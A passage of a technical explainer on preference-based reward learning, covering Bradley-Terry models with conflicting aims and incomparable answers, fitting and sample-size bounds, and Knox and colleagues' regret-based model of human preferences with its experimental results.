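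To learn about the two aims separately, the learner has to use the "incomparable" answers, which makes the fitting problem harder. Maximum likelihood minimises a loss, the sum of the negative log probabilities of the observed answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model with linear features, this loss is convex, so an algorithm that moves steadily downhill will reach the best fit.

In the table, the loss for an "incomparable" answer is 0.08 when the gaps are (5, −5) or, by symmetry, (−5, 5). At the midpoint, (0, 0), it is 1.74, so the loss isn't convex and the algorithm can get stuck at a worse fit. Drago and colleagues prove that no model can avoid this if it treats large conflicts as incomparable and ties as equally good.

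With d aims and k features, the best possible fit after N answers has an error, measured as the divergence between the true and predicted answer probabilities, of at most order d^(3/2) × k/√N. Under this bound, reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many answers, compared with about ten times under the earlier bound for Bradley-Terry answers with linear features. If the algorithm gets stuck before finding the best fit, the bound has an extra term, proportional to the share of incomparable answers, that more answers don't shrink. This possible bias comes from the fitting procedure, not from the person. With two aims and a fixed number of features, the learner can remove it by solving a longer but manageable series of convex problems.

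The questions also have to be more varied. With k features, the learner needs at least k(k + 1)/2 different feature differences to identify the reward as far as the answers allow. For five features that is 15, whereas an ordinary linear reward needs five. Even then, the learner can't tell which of two aims is which, or how strongly they conflict. With three or more aims, infinitely many sets of separate rewards fit the answers equally well. The learner can still identify the summed reward in every case.

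### Judging the outcome or the decision

The models so far assume that people judge behaviour by its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. For a short segment of behaviour with deterministic outcomes, they define regret as

regret = best return available at the start − (rewards collected + best return still available at the end).

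Suppose an agent is trying to reach a goal and gets a reward of −1 for each step. One two-step segment heads straight for the goal, and another moves away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The first segment has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, so a Bradley-Terry model based on regret predicts that people prefer the first 98% of the time.

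Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better by teaching online workers a delivery game with known rewards and showing them pairs of three-step segments. They collected 1,812 answers from 50 people. The regret model fit held-out answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer the person gave, so neither model predicts individual answers well.

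With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With 181 or more, both always did. However, the researchers had added a second batch of questions specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, its policy did worse than acting at random.

When two complete runs start in the same state and outcomes are deterministic, the two models make the same predictions. They differ when the starting states differ, as in the earlier example with rewards of 0 and 1 in state s1, and 2 and 3 in state s2:

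| Trajectory | True reward | Regret | Reward learned from regret-based answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| τ2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| τ3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| τ4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

A person who judges decisions prefers τ2 to τ3, because τ2 takes the best action available in its state. A learner that assumes people compare summed rewards will learn the values in the last column, and more answers will only make it more certain of them. The learned policy is still optimal, since a2 is the better action in both states. But if the environment later lets the agent choose its starting state, the learned values will give it no reason to prefer s2, and it may lose 2 units of reward.

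*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the mistake of treating the optimal advantage, which is the negative of an action's regret, as the reward. This mistake matters more for Drago and colleagues' goal of learning a reward that transfers to new settings than for finding a good policy in the current one. The formulas for the number of answers still apply, but they now describe how accurately the learner estimates the advantage, not the reward.

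Answers can also be more useful when people judge decisions rather than outcomes. In the earlier choice between a risky and a safe action, noise-free answers about outcomes couldn't show which action was better. A person who judges decisions would prefer a run with the better action even if it turned out badly, so one noise-free answer would identify that action. The person must be able to recognise the better action, though, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely when people lack expertise.

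People may be able to judge by either summed reward or regret, and training or interface design may influence which they use. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores this idea, and notes that summed reward remains appealing because it makes learning a reward simpler. With the regret model, a learner has to re-estimate the best achievable return each time it revises the reward.
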